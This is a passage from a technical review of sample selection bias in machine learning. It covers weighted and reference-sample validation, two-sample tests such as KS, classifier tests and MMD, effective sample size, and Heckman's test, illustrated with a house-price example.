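random grades, although it holds about 3,400. A service with a thousand times as much traffic, the same grading rate and the same correlation would collect 3.4 million grades, and these too would be worth 63. The error in the average is about an eighth of the standard deviation of the ratings, more than seven times the standard error of a random sample of 3,400.

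Splitting the grades into random folds cannot expose this failure, because folds from a biased sample all share its bias, and the spread between them does not reveal it. Kawano and colleagues can validate their own estimates this way because their graded responses are a random sample, so each random fold is one too.

An automatic judge does not solve the problem either. In a common method, a language model scores every response, and the evaluator corrects the average score by the judge's average error on the graded responses. In these data, the judge's scores for chosen and rejected responses differed by about 5 points, while the users' ratings differed by about 28. The judge's errors therefore differed between chosen and rejected responses, so a graded sample with too many rejected ones gives the wrong correction.

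### Weighted validation

Sugiyama and colleagues' remedy is to multiply each held-out loss by the case's importance weight, $w(x) = p(x)/p(x \mid S = 1)$. If selection depends only on features, then

$$\mathbb{E}[w(x)\,L \mid S = 1] = \int \frac{p(x)}{p(x \mid S = 1)}\,\mathbb{E}[L \mid x]\;p(x \mid S = 1)\,dx = \mathbb{E}[L]$$

so the weighted average estimates the population risk. The argument works for any loss and any learning method. In the two districts, western houses get a weight of 5/9 and eastern ones a weight of 5, and the weighted loss of predicting 240 is $0.9 \times \tfrac{5}{9} \times 1{,}600 + 0.1 \times 5 \times 129{,}600 = 65{,}600$, the true figure. In Sugiyama and colleagues' regression, letting weighted cross-validation choose the power brought the test error down from 0.356 to 0.077.

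Weighting makes the estimate noisier. The developer needs about nine times as many weighted houses as random ones to estimate the loss in the two districts equally precisely. With ten held-out houses, there is a 35% chance that none is eastern, and the weighted estimate is then below 900. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection*, show that this pattern is typical when the sample is narrower than the population. The estimate is right on average, but in small validation sets it is usually somewhat too low and occasionally far too high, which leads to a poor choice of penalty. In their example with one feature, the effect had nearly vanished at 32 cases, though they expect problems with more features to need more.

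Kouw, Krijthe and Loog (2017), in *Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias*, reduce the noise in importance-weighted validation by using the fact that the weights have an expected value of 1. If the weights in a validation set average more than 1, the error estimate is probably too high, so they subtract a multiple of the excess. In simulations, ordinary weighted cross-validation did much worse in the tenth of datasets with the most uneven weights, but the corrected version did not. For deep networks, *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) computes the weights from the features the network has learned, which usually differ less between sample and population than the raw inputs do.

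No adjustment of this kind helps if selection leaves a region empty, as it did in Fan and Davidson's datasets. At Monedo, weighted validation misjudged the AUC by about 0.128, slightly more than the 0.123 error from validation that ignored the rejected applicants. The weighted sample still contained only people the lender had accepted. Kozodoi and colleagues reduced the error to 0.011 by adding the rejected applicants with simulated outcomes, drawn at random using the probabilities an earlier scoring model gave them. This relies on the earlier model being reasonably good.

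When selection depends on the outcome, weighting by features can fail in validation just as it failed for the straight line fitted to houses below the median price. With weights that restore the population's mix of sizes, the perfectly flexible learner scores 0.20 on held-out houses from those records, better than its unweighted 0.26, although its population risk is 1.10. The true relation has a population risk of 0.50 but a weighted score of 0.80, four times the learner's, so the weighted test selects the wrong model.

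The organisers of a designed survey set the selection probabilities and can use them to weight the validation data, but *When Does Survey-Aware Cross-Validation Matter?* (2026) found that doing so made no difference in three US health surveys.

### Validation on a random reference sample

*SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) compared five ways to choose a model's settings without outcomes from the population, across 51 cases of shifted data. Weighted validation and circular validation, a relative of reverse testing, tracked the true accuracy best. Both still did clearly worse than validation on population cases with known outcomes.

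Such cases form a reference sample, and if they are a random draw, the average loss on them is an unbiased estimate of population risk, however the training data were selected. Zhang, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *On design-unbiased algorithmic Machine Learning*, give conditions under which this holds for any learning algorithm, with no assumption about the true relation. Every member of the population must have a known, non-zero chance of entering the sample, and the split between training and test cases must follow a known random rule. A simple random sample that the developer splits at random meets both conditions. If the chances are unequal, the developer has to weight the errors, but the weights come from the sampling plan and don't have to be estimated.

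A small random sample from the population can be enough to detect the failure. With 100 random houses from the example population, the estimated risk of the line fitted to the cheaper half would have a standard error of about 0.13, so the developer could tell the true risk of 0.95 from the 0.27 estimated from the records. The same 100 houses would also show that the line has lower risk than the flexible learner, since the average difference in loss is 0.15 with a standard error of about 0.04.

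The outcomes can be expensive to obtain. To get them, Monedo had to lend money to people it would normally have turned away, and two thirds of the random loans went bad. A developer who tries hundreds of settings on the same 100 houses will also begin to fit the model to those houses, and so needs further random cases for a final estimate.

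## Detecting selection by comparing the sample with the population

The features of population cases are often easy to obtain even when their outcomes are not. A lender keeps the application forms of people it turned down, and a tax office has the floor area of every house in town. A developer can compare the selected sample's features with these records before training a model.

### Group shares and averages

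The quickest check needs only published totals. Liu and colleagues note that registries and census data often give the full joint distribution of a few basic variables, such as age, sex and income, and the mean and variance of others. If a feature has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in the population, and mean $\bar{x}_S$ among $n$ training cases, the developer computes

$$z = \frac{\bar{x}_S - \mu}{\sigma/\sqrt{n}}$$

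In a random sample, $z$ lies between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time. For groups with population shares $\pi_j$ and $n_j$ training cases each, the matching quantity is

$$X^2 = \sum_j \frac{(n_j - n\pi_j)^2}{n\pi_j}$$

With two groups, a random sample gives $X^2$ above 3.84 only 5% of the time. In the town with two districts, 900 of the 1,000 records are for western houses where we would expect 500, so $X^2 = 640$. In the example population, houses below the median price have an average size of −0.56, and 1,000 such records give a $z$ of about −18.

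A sample's averages can match the population's even when the sample is far from random. If house sizes are normally distributed with variance 1, a sample of only the houses within half a standard deviation of the mean has the same mean size as the population, but its variance is 0.081. A sample can also match the population on each feature separately but not on combinations of features. Suppose half of a town's houses are large, half are central, and size and location are unrelated. In the records, 45% of the houses are small and central, 45% are large and suburban, and the other two kinds are 5% each. Half of the recorded houses are large and half are central, as in the town, but large central houses make up 5% of the records and 25% of the town.

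### One test per feature

With a reference sample of individual population cases, even without outcomes, the developer can compare whole distributions. For a numerical feature, the usual choice is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

$$D = \max_z \left| F_S(z) - F(z) \right|$$

$F_S(z)$ is the share of training cases with a value of at most $z$, and $F(z)$ is the same share in the reference sample. The largest gap between them is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about $1.36\sqrt{1/n + 1/m}$, where $n$ and $m$ are the sizes of the training and reference samples. If the training sample contains only houses below the median price, 75% of them are smaller than average, compared with 50% of all houses, and this gap of 0.25 is the largest. With 100 cases in each sample, the threshold is 0.19, so the gap is significant.

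A developer who tests 20 independent features at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the sample is random. With the Bonferroni correction, the developer declares a difference only if the smallest p-value is below $0.05/K$, where $K$ is the number of features. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5% however the features are related, but it misses some weak differences.

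In *Detecting Fractures in Classifier Performance*, Cieslak and Chawla ran a KS test on each feature of nine datasets, without the correction. They removed half of the test cases, either at random or by choosing those with the highest values of one feature. In a further version they also hid that feature, so that only related features could reveal the selection. They repeated this for every feature. The table gives the average share of features that differed significantly between training and test data in four of the datasets.

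| Dataset | Features | Nothing removed | Random half removed | Top half of one feature removed | Top half removed, feature hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 49 | 0% | 0.5% | 40% | 39% |
| E-State | 12 | 0% | 0.7% | 17% | 14% |
| Satimage | 36 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Page | 10 | 30% | 10% | 59% | 54% |

Hiding the feature made little difference, because selection on one feature also shifts the features that correlate with it. On Page, 30% of the features differed before any removal, and this share fell when a random half of the test cases was removed. Cieslak and Chawla attribute the fall to the loss of unusual values, but smaller samples also give every test less power. Their suggested rule is to suspect selection when about 30% of the features differ. That rule would miss the removal on E-State, where on average only two of the 12 features differed. The Bonferroni rule handles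 such cases better, because one strongly shifted feature is enough to trigger it.

To find which features differ most, they recommend the Hellinger distance. It compares the share of cases in each category or range of values, $a_j$ in one sample and $b_j$ in the other:

$$H = \sqrt{\sum_j \left(\sqrt{a_j} - \sqrt{b_j}\right)^2}$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ for distributions with no overlap. For the two districts it is 0.46.

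Developers should remove row numbers and other identifiers before testing. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, injected artificial changes into a table of 137.5 million rows from the online shop Trendyol. The corrected Kolmogorov–Smirnov test flagged every block of rows, changed or not, because some columns resembled identifiers.

### A classifier that separates sample from population

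Testing features one at a time cannot detect the missing large central houses, because each feature has the right distribution on its own. A classifier can use all the features together. The developer labels the training cases 0 and the reference cases 1, mixes equal numbers of both, and trains a model to predict the label from the features. If the sample is a random draw, no model can do better than guessing.

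Peng, Vucetic and Obradovic, in *Correcting Sampling Bias in Structural Genomics through Iterative Selection of Underrepresented Targets*, call this model a contrast classifier. With enough data, its estimated probability $c(x)$ that a case comes from the population approaches

$$c(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x) + p(x \mid S = 1)}$$

A value above 0.5 means that cases like $x$ are under-represented in the sample. Rearranging the formula gives both the selection probability and the importance weight:

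$$P(S = 1 \mid x) = P(S = 1)\,\frac{1 - c(x)}{c(x)} \qquad w(x) = \frac{c(x)}{1 - c(x)}$$

In the two districts, $c$ is 0.83 for eastern houses and 0.36 for western ones, which gives the correct weights of 5 and 5/9. The best classifier labels eastern houses "population" and western ones "sample". It correctly labels 50% of the population cases and 90% of the sample cases, or 70% of a balanced mix. For the records with too few large central houses, a classifier can also be right 70% of the time, but only if it can combine the two features. A logistic regression with one coefficient per feature would be right only 50% of the time.

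Peng and colleagues also used the classifier to decide which cases to add. Biologists had determined the three-dimensional structure of about 25,000 of the more than 1.5 million known proteins, and these were not representative. In one plant species, 838 of 14,988 proteins had a known structure or a close relative with one. Peng and colleagues repeatedly picked the 50 proteins with the highest $c$, treated them as part of the sample and retrained the classifier. They measured the remaining bias by the typical distance of $c$ from 0.5 over all the proteins. This distance was 0.006 after 500 additions, compared with 0.024 after adding 500 proteins at random. The procedure doesn't need outcomes until the end, so biologists could choose all 500 proteins before determining any of their structures.

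#### Testing whether the classifier beats chance

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, turn the classifier into a formal test. The developer splits the mixed data at random, trains on one part and measures accuracy on the other. On a random sample, accuracy over $n$ held-out cases is approximately normal with mean 0.5 and variance $1/(4n)$. With 200 held-out cases, an accuracy above 55.8% is therefore significant at the 5% level. If the classifier's true accuracy is $0.5 + \epsilon$, the chance of detecting the difference at that level is approximately

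$$\Phi\left(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{n} - 1.645/2}{\sqrt{1/4 - \epsilon^2}}\right)$$

For the two districts, the classifier is right 70% of the time ($\epsilon = 0.2$), and 50 held-out cases give a 90% chance of detecting the selection. A classifier that is right 52% of the time needs about 3,900 held-out cases for an 80% chance.

Cases used to train the classifier cannot also be used for the test, so the developer has to balance a better classifier against a larger held-out set. *Conformal C2ST* (2025) describes a variant of the test that is less sensitive to this choice, and reports that it kept its power on altered images even when the classifier was weak.

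### The kernel two-sample test

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two samples without training a classifier. It uses a kernel $K$, the same kind of similarity score that kernel methods use for prediction, and combines three averages:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \underbrace{\overline{K(x, x')}}_{\text{both from sample}} + \underbrace{\overline{K(x, x')}}_{\text{both from population}} - 2\,\underbrace{\overline{K(x, x')}}_{\text{one from each}}$$

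The first two averages leave out the comparison of a case with itself. If the two samples come from the same distribution, cases are as similar across samples as within them, and the result is close to zero. In the example of the two districts, the kernel could equal 1 for houses in the same district and 0 otherwise. Two random records are from the same district with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. The probability is 0.5 for two random houses from the town, and for a random record and a random house from the town. The squared MMD is therefore $0.82 + 0.5 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0.32$. For numerical features, a common choice is a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth based on the median distance between cases.

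The developer sets the threshold by pooling the two samples, shuffling the pool into two random groups of the original sizes $B$ times, and recomputing the statistic each time. According to *MMD Two-sample Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Missing Data* (2024), the threshold at level $\alpha$ is the $\lceil \alpha(B + 1) \rceil$-th largest of the recomputed values and the observed one. With 199 shuffles and a 5% level, the observed value must exceed the tenth largest of 200. Shuffling controls false alarms at any sample size, but it is slow. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) gives 100 to 1,000 as the usual number of shuffles and proposes a test that is hundreds of times faster but has less power.

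Approximating the kernel with random features makes the calculation fast enough for very large tables. In the Trendyol experiment, this approximation detected 80% of the strong changes and raised false alarms in 3% of the unchanged blocks, averaged over four types of change. It compared an artificial outcome as well as features. The method could not reliably detect changes that affected fewer than 0.6% of the rows.

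### A comparison of the tests

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared these tests on two image sets, handwritten digits and small photographs. They altered the test images in ten ways, such as adding noise, rotating them or removing some of one class. They applied each alteration to 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images and repeated the tests on five random splits of the data. The table gives the share of these alterations that each method detected at the 5% level, by the number of test images.

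| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| KS tests on a model's class probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Chi-squared test on a model's predicted classes | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Classifier two-sample test | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| MMD on raw pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% | – |
| MMD on 32 numbers per image from an untrained network | 20% | 43% | 61% | – |

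Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that separate KS tests with the Bonferroni correction did about as well as MMD. The tests worked best on the class probabilities from a model that already classified the images. A developer can therefore run an existing model on the sample and the population and compare the two sets of predictions. Cieslak and Chawla also recommend starting with the predictions, although they use a different test. Comparing predictions misses any difference that doesn't affect the model's output. For example, a model that predicts 240 thousand for every house in the two districts makes identical predictions for the records and the town, but its loss is more than four times as high in the town.

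Most of the alterations corrupt the images, which selection does not do. The alteration closest to selection removes some or all images of one class. With 1,000 test images, the KS tests on class probabilities detected it 40% of the time and MMD 30% of the time. With 10,000 images, the KS tests detected it 70% of the time. Some of these removals are very slight, since removing a tenth of one class lowers its share of the images only from about 10% to about 9%.

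No single test is best for every kind of difference. In simulations with 250 cases per sample, *ASK-NN* (2026) found that MMD was among the strongest tests for differences in the mean, but that a nearest-neighbour test was better for differences in variance. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) found MMD weak on data with ten features when only a subgroup of cases had changed. Lopez-Paz and Oquab's classifier test detected every difference between five pairs of topics in research papers, while the standard MMD test detected 88% to 100%, depending on the pair. The developer does not know the kind of difference in advance, so it seems sensible to run both a classifier test and separate tests on each feature.

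### Measuring how severe the selection is

A significant result shows that the sample differs from the population, but in a large sample even a trivial difference is significant. If 50.5% of 100,000 records come from the west of a town split evenly between west and east, the p-value is about 0.002, although this imbalance would have a negligible effect on nearly any model.

The importance weights give a better measure of severity. The effective sample size is

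$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size is roughly the number of random cases that would estimate an average as precisely as the weighted sample does. In 1,000 records from the two districts, 900 have a weight of 5/9 and 100 have a weight of 5. The weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to 2,778, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/2,778, or 360. In the sample with 50.5% western houses, 100,000 records have an effective sample size of 99,990.

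Published totals are sometimes enough for a first estimate. Graduates make up 79% of Takada and Izumi's agency records but 35% of the official data. Correcting for this gives graduates a weight of 0.44 and others a weight of 3.1, so 1,000 records have an effective sample size of about 460 when weighted on education alone.

The effective share of the sample, $n_{\text{eff}}/n$, approaches the inverse of the average squared weight as the sample grows. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, connect this share to learning through an existing bound on how far the weighted training loss can fall below the population risk. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the share, so a share of 0.36 makes it 1.67 times as large as for a random sample.

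They also prove that adding a feature can never raise the limit of this share. If ten independent features would each leave 90% of the sample on their own, together they leave 35%, and thirty such features leave 4%. They therefore advise developers to select features or reduce their number before weighting. But if the developer drops a feature that affects both selection and the outcome, like the doctors' frailty score, the weights cannot correct for the selection.

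#### Empty regions

The effective sample size can equal the number of records even when the sample misses half of the population. Suppose the records leave out every house larger than the median and include the rest. Every recorded house then has the same weight, 0.5, so 1,000 records have an effective sample size of 1,000. The average weight does show that houses are missing, because correct weights, averaged over the sample, equal the share of the population that the sample covers, which here is one half.

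When the weights are estimated, it is safer to look directly at the population cases that have few or no counterparts in the sample. Peng and colleagues find the value of $c$ that only 5% of training cases exceed, and treat population cases above it as under-represented. If the sample were random, about 5% of the population would lie above this value. For the sample of houses below the median price, 22% of the population does, and all of these houses are more than 0.76 standard deviations larger than average.

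A group with no training cases may have had no chance of being selected, or only a small one. If a random sample of the same size would contain about 50 members of the group and the records contain none, the group's selection probability is probably less than 6% of the average, but it need not be zero. We can tell whether it is zero only if we know how cases entered the records, for example whether a legal price limit excluded the group.

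Liu and colleagues suggest two overlap checks for medical data. The first is to estimate each person's selection probability from the known causes of selection, then use a KS test to compare the distribution of these probabilities in the sample and the population. The second is to compute the design effect, $n/n_{\text{eff}}$, which is 2.8 in the two districts. They suggest that cautious users look for a value well below 10. In their simulations, the design effect averaged at least 50 when only 1,000 population cases were available and less than 4 with 100,000. A high design effect can therefore reflect a small reference dataset as well as strong selection.

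### Detectable differences that do no harm

Selection distorts a model's average training loss only if it correlates with that loss, so differences in features unrelated to the loss are harmless, however easy they are to detect. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects from angles between 0° and 175° and applied it to the same objects from the other side. Their tests detected the difference, but the classifier was as accurate as before. They also found a significant difference between the official training and test sets of handwritten digits, which researchers had assumed were split at random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, but the effect on accuracy was negligible.

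Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested how often such alarms occur by applying tabular foundation models to 14 datasets with shifted test data. On seven of these, the shift did little or no harm, which they defined as an accuracy loss of at most 4.8 percentage points. Even with batches of only 128 cases, the MMD test raised an alarm every time on five of the seven, including one where accuracy rose by 9.4 points. It detected the seven harmful shifts between 68% and 100% of the time, but because it raised alarms almost regardless of harm, an alarm was not very informative.

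Nguyen and colleagues' method briefly retrains the last layers of the foundation model to contradict its earlier predictions on the new cases while still classifying known cases correctly. If this is easy, the model was probably unsure about the new cases, and the method raises an alarm. With the better of two foundation models for each dataset, it detected six of the seven harmful shifts at least 99% of the time and raised no alarm on four of the seven harmless ones at least 92% of the time. On two other harmless shifts, it raised an alarm almost every time. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Nguyen and colleagues tuned the learning rate using known shifted data. They also prove that no method relying on features alone can separate harmful from harmless shifts perfectly, because harm depends on whether the new cases fall where the model makes mistakes.

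### A bound on a medical model's loss

Liu and colleagues go from differences in the population to the loss itself. They want to know how badly a model trained at one hospital, say, could do in the whole country, when nobody has the country's features and outcomes. They divide the causes of selection into a set $u$, such as income and education, whose joint distribution in the population the developer has, and a set $v$, such as disability, for which the developer has records in the sample but only the mean and variance in the population. The bound is

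$$R(f) \leq \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{p(u)}{p(u \mid S = 1)} \times \frac{\max_v\, p(x, y \mid u, v, S = 1)}{p(x, y \mid u, S = 1)} \times L(y, f(x)) \;\middle|\; S = 1\right]$$

The first fraction is the importance weight for $u$. The second allows for the unknown distribution of $v$. Among people with the same $u$, the population's distribution of features and outcomes is an average of the distributions at each value of $v$, so the probability of any combination of features and outcome cannot exceed its largest probability at a single value of $v$. The developer can measure the probabilities at each value of $v$ in the sample, because selection depends only on $u$ and $v$.

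Suppose everyone has the same income and education, and a model misclassifies 5% of people without a disability and 20% of people with one. If 10% of the sample has a disability, the sample error rate is 6.5%. If the developer records only whether each prediction is right, the bound is 20%, which is what the error rate would be if everyone had a disability. With more detailed features the bound can be higher, because the formula picks the worst $v$ separately for each combination of features and outcome.

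The developer may not know which variables belong in $v$. Liu and colleagues fit a selection model that makes the weighted sample averages match the published population averages, then keep the variables whose coefficients differ clearly from zero.

They tested the bound on 255,612 participants in All of Us, a US health research programme, by simulating selection on causes such as income and insurance. Across 30 prediction tasks, the bound was at or above the true loss, within a small tolerance, in 97% of cases. The best standard weighting method did so in 82%. This comparison favours the bound, because the weighting methods estimate the loss, and an unbiased estimate would be too low about half the time. Weighting by the known causes alone was closer on average, 0.01 below the true log loss, while the bound was 0.06 above it. But a developer deciding whether a model is safe to use may well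 prefer an overestimate.

They also treated patients from a single Boston hospital as the selected sample and All of Us as the population. For predicting high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, where the true loss was known, the bound was close to it and far more accurate than the weighting methods. These are only two real tasks, and the bound can fall below the true loss if some kinds of people are absent from the sample, or if selection depends on something that the sample does not record.

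### Passing every test does not show that the relation is right

All the tests on features compare $p(x \mid S = 1)$ with $p(x)$, so they give no information about $p(y \mid x)$. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) swapped the labels of two easily confused classes in a region containing 22% of a dataset. Since the features did not change, the MMD was exactly zero.

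Selection can also bias the recorded prices without changing the mix of house sizes. Suppose the prices come from a website where buyers post what they paid, and only buyers who paid less than the average for a house of that size do so. In the example population, half of the houses of every size enter the records. The mix of sizes then matches the population exactly, so a classifier that sees only size cannot tell the two apart better than chance, every importance weight is 1, and 1,000 records have an effective sample size of 1,000. But the recorded prices are on average 0.56 too low at every size, so a line fitted to them has the correct slope but a population risk of 0.82 instead of 0.50. A hold-out test on the records would give an error of 0.18.

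When the tests find a difference, they cannot show whether selection also depends on the outcome. With a price ceiling at the median, the recorded houses are clearly too small on average, so a developer might weight them by size, but this makes the fitted line worse. The weights still look reasonable, since 1,000 weighted records typically count as about 500, compared with 360 in the two districts, where weighting gives the correct average price.

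## Detecting selection that depends on the outcome

Tests on features cannot show whether selection depends on price, so a developer who suspects a price ceiling has to look at the prices.

### Traces in the selected sample

In 1,000 records drawn only from houses below the median price in the example population, about 80 prices lie within 0.1 of the highest. In a random sample of 1,000 houses, on average fewer than one other price is that close to the highest. A histogram of the truncated records rises up to the cutoff and stops, instead of tapering off as it would for a random sample.

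A sharp edge in the histogram of outcomes can appear without selection. Exam marks stop at 100 because that is the top of the scale. If the law caps rents, the population has the same edge as the sample. A tax that jumps at a certain price makes some buyers and sellers settle just below it, although other houses still sell for more. Selection can also leave a smooth histogram. In the FHA data, recorded prices thinned out gradually because the ceiling applied to the mortgage, not the price.

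The residuals (the gaps between recorded prices and the fitted line) give a second clue. In the full population, prices at any size are symmetric around their average, with a standard deviation of 0.71. The ceiling removes the upper part of this spread, and removes more for larger houses. The line fitted to the records is $-0.585 + 0.377x$, so no residual can exceed $0.585 - 0.377x$.

| Size $x$ | Standard deviation of recorded prices | Skewness of recorded prices | Highest possible residual |
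|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.67 | −0.22 | 1.34 |
| −1 | 0.56 | −0.59 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.43 | −1.00 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.32 | −1.32 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.24 | −1.54 | −0.17 |

Negative skewness means the long tail is on the low side. On a plot of residuals against size, the points fill the area under a sloping straight edge, and every recorded house of size 2 sold for less than the line predicts. But prices may vary less among large houses even without selection, for example if most of them stand on one uniform estate. Taking logarithms can also turn a symmetric outcome into one with a long lower tail. Any outcome with a natural maximum produces the same sloping edge.

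Predictions can bunch under the ceiling as well. The perfectly flexible learner's predictions are between −0.56 and 0 for the larger half of the town's homes, but range from −0.56 to below −1.45 for the smaller half. Prices might also level off because buyers care little about extra space beyond a certain size. A strong penalty compresses predictions too, but usually at both ends.

### When a sample alone can reveal truncation

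In the nineteenth century, Francis Galton tried to estimate the average running time of horses from records that left out every horse slower than a cutoff (De, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Detecting Low-Degree Truncation*). He could do this because he assumed that running times follow a normal distribution. Recent theoretical work studies whether an analyst can tell if a sample has been truncated, and its results also rely on assumptions about the population.

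De, Nadimpalli and Servedio (2023), in *Testing Convex Truncation*, test whether an unknown rule has kept only the cases inside some convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. They assume each case has $d$ measurements that are independent and standard normal in the population. A price ceiling leaves a convex region, and so does a rule that keeps only mid-range prices. If the region is symmetric around the population mean, the retained cases lie closer to that mean on average than the population does, so the test compares their average squared distance from it with the population average, $d$.

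Checking only the average squared price fails when the ceiling is at the median. The ceiling then removes one of two mirror-image halves of the population, so the average squared price in the records is 1, the same as in the whole population. The general test therefore also uses the average price. In the records this is −0.80, which squares to 0.64, while for a random sample of 1,000 the square would be about 0.001. The test needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ cases, where $\epsilon$ is the share of the population that the rule removed. Any method needs at least on the order of $d/\epsilon$.

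De, Li and colleagues allow many other known distributions, and regions that need not be convex, as long as a polynomial inequality of degree $k$ defines the region. The test then needs on the order of $d^{k/2}/\epsilon^2$ cases. They point out that the region must be limited somehow, because an analyst cannot detect the removal of a tiny share of the population or of an arbitrarily complex region. Suppose prices fall into a million equally likely intervals and a hidden rule discards half of the intervals at random. Among 1,000 records, the expected number of pairs that share an interval is 0.5 without the rule and 1 with it, which is too small a difference to detect the rule. Such a rule would barely harm a model, though, because it removes cheap and expensive houses alike.

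The assumption of a known population distribution is a much bigger obstacle in practice. Without it, a sample containing only houses below the median price could equally have come from a town where no house sells above that price. *Mean Testing under Truncation beyond Gaussian* (2026) proves a result of this kind for tests of an average. Suppose 99% of houses have an average price of 0 and the other 1%, all more expensive than the rest, have an average of 10. The true average is 0.1, but if the 1% are missing, the data cannot be distinguished from a random sample from a town with an average of 0. Limiting how heavy the tails can be reduces the possible error but doesn't remove it.

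Assuming that the data are normal is of limited help. *Gaussian Mean Testing under Truncation* (2025) studies how to test whether the average of normal data is zero when part of the distribution is missing. An analyst who knows which part is missing can compare the sample average with the average that zero-centred data would have in the remaining region. If the missing part is unknown and the shift in the average is small relative to the missing part, the test is impossible.

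### Heckman's test

A developer who also has the features of the unselected cases can use Heckman's test. A tax office's list of every house in town would be enough if it marked the houses that appear in the sales records. The test assumes, as before, that a case enters the sample when $w + v > 0$, where $w$ is a score based on known characteristics and $v$ represents the unrecorded influences.

1. Fit a probit regression, which models the selection probability as $\Phi(w)$, to all cases, selected and unselected.
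2. Compute the inverse Mills ratio $\lambda(w)$, the average of $v$ among selected cases with that score, for each selected case.
3. Regress the outcome on the features and $\lambda(w)$, using the selected cases only.
4. Test whether the coefficient on $\lambda(w)$ is zero.

That coefficient estimates $c$, the covariance between $v$ and the noise in the outcome. If $c$ is zero, $\lambda$ drops out of the outcome equation, so the ordinary standard error is valid for this test as long as the noise has the same spread for every case.

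In the example population the probit regression gives $w = -x$, and the final regression gives the correct slope of 0.707 and a coefficient of −0.707 on $\lambda$. This works only because $\lambda$ is curved. Among the recorded houses, size explains 92% of the variation in $\lambda$, so the test needs about twelve times as many records as it would if the two were unrelated. By a rough calculation, an 80% chance of detecting the ceiling at the 5% level requires about 350 records. *Copula based generalized additive models with non-random sample selection* (2015) notes that $\lambda$ is often close to a straight line over most of its range. *Foul or Fair?* (Puhani, 1997) surveys simulation studies and strongly recommends checking how closely $\lambda$ follows the other predictors before choosing an estimator.

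#### How curvature and non-normal noise mislead the test

When the test relies on the curve in $\lambda$, a curve in the true relation can pass for selection. Suppose the mix of sizes in the records is the same as before but selection depends on size alone, and suppose the true relation bends slightly:

$$y = 0.707x - 0.085x^2 + e$$

The coefficient on $\lambda$ is again about −0.71, and with 1,000 records it would usually be significant. The bend lowers the price of a house of size 1 by only 0.085.

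The test can also miss real selection. If $v$ is uniformly rather than normally distributed, its average among selected cases falls linearly as $w$ rises. When $w$ depends only on size, a regression that includes size absorbs this linear trend into the slope. The slope is then wrong, but the coefficient on $\lambda$ is zero.

Non-normal noise alone does not cause false alarms in the two-step test. If selection depends only on features and the outcome equation is right, the coefficient on $\lambda$ is zero whatever the shape of $\lambda$. However, Yamagata and Orme (2005), in *On testing sample selection bias under the multicollinearity problem*, found that maximum likelihood, which fits both equations at once, can falsely indicate severe selection bias when the noise is non-normal and $\lambda$ is highly collinear with the features. The usual t-test on $\lambda$ can also be unreliable in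 that situation.

Tests for selection can also be unreliable when the spread of the noise differs between cases. In simulations of such data, *A Generalized Heckman Model With Varying Sample Selection Bias and Dispersion Parameters* (2020) found that the tests had roughly the intended rate of false alarms only when the fitted model allowed for the uneven spread.

#### A variable that affects only selection

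Winship and Mare say that the method usually needs at least one variable that affects selection but has no direct effect on the outcome. Such a variable changes $\lambda$ independently of the features, so the test no longer depends on $\lambda$ being a curved function of them. In the earlier example of working women, having young children is such a variable. Among women who work, mothers of young children earn 0.123 more in log wages, and their $\lambda$ is higher by 0.616. Dividing the first difference by the second gives 0.2, the true covariance.

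The calculation is valid only if children have no effect on the wage a woman can get. If employers offer mothers about 12% less, this cancels the effect of selection, so working mothers earn the same as other working women and the test detects no selection. If employers offer mothers 12% less and there is no selection on unrecorded traits, the test gives a coefficient of −0.2. The wages of working women therefore cannot distinguish selection from lower offers to mothers.

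Under a strict price ceiling, no such variable exists, because anything that affects whether a house enters the records does so by affecting its price. The developer can therefore use only the curve.

*Testing for Quantile Sample Selection* (2019) drops the assumptions about the shape of both equations. Its test checks whether the estimated selection probability helps to predict the outcome once the features are in the model. A positive result may mean selection or an omitted variable related to the selection probability. A follow-up test therefore uses only cases whose selection probability is close to one. Selection can hardly distort the outcomes of such cases, so if the probability still predicts them, an omitted variable is the more likely explanation. This restriction can leave few cases to test. In the example population, only about 45 of 1,000 records are for houses with a selection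 probability above 97.7%.

### Outcomes for a small random sample

The random reference sample used for validation also provides the test that needs the least theory. If the price ceiling is at the median, each random house has an even chance of costing more than every house in the records. A developer who looks up the prices of ten random houses has a one in 1,024 chance of finding none above the ceiling.

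Selection is seldom so strict, and then the residuals are more informative. The line fitted to the recorded houses has an average residual of zero on those records. On random houses the average is 0.585, because the line predicts too little. If the residuals on random cases have standard deviation $\sigma$ and average $\Delta$, the number of cases needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference from zero at the 5% level is about

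$$m \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{8\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

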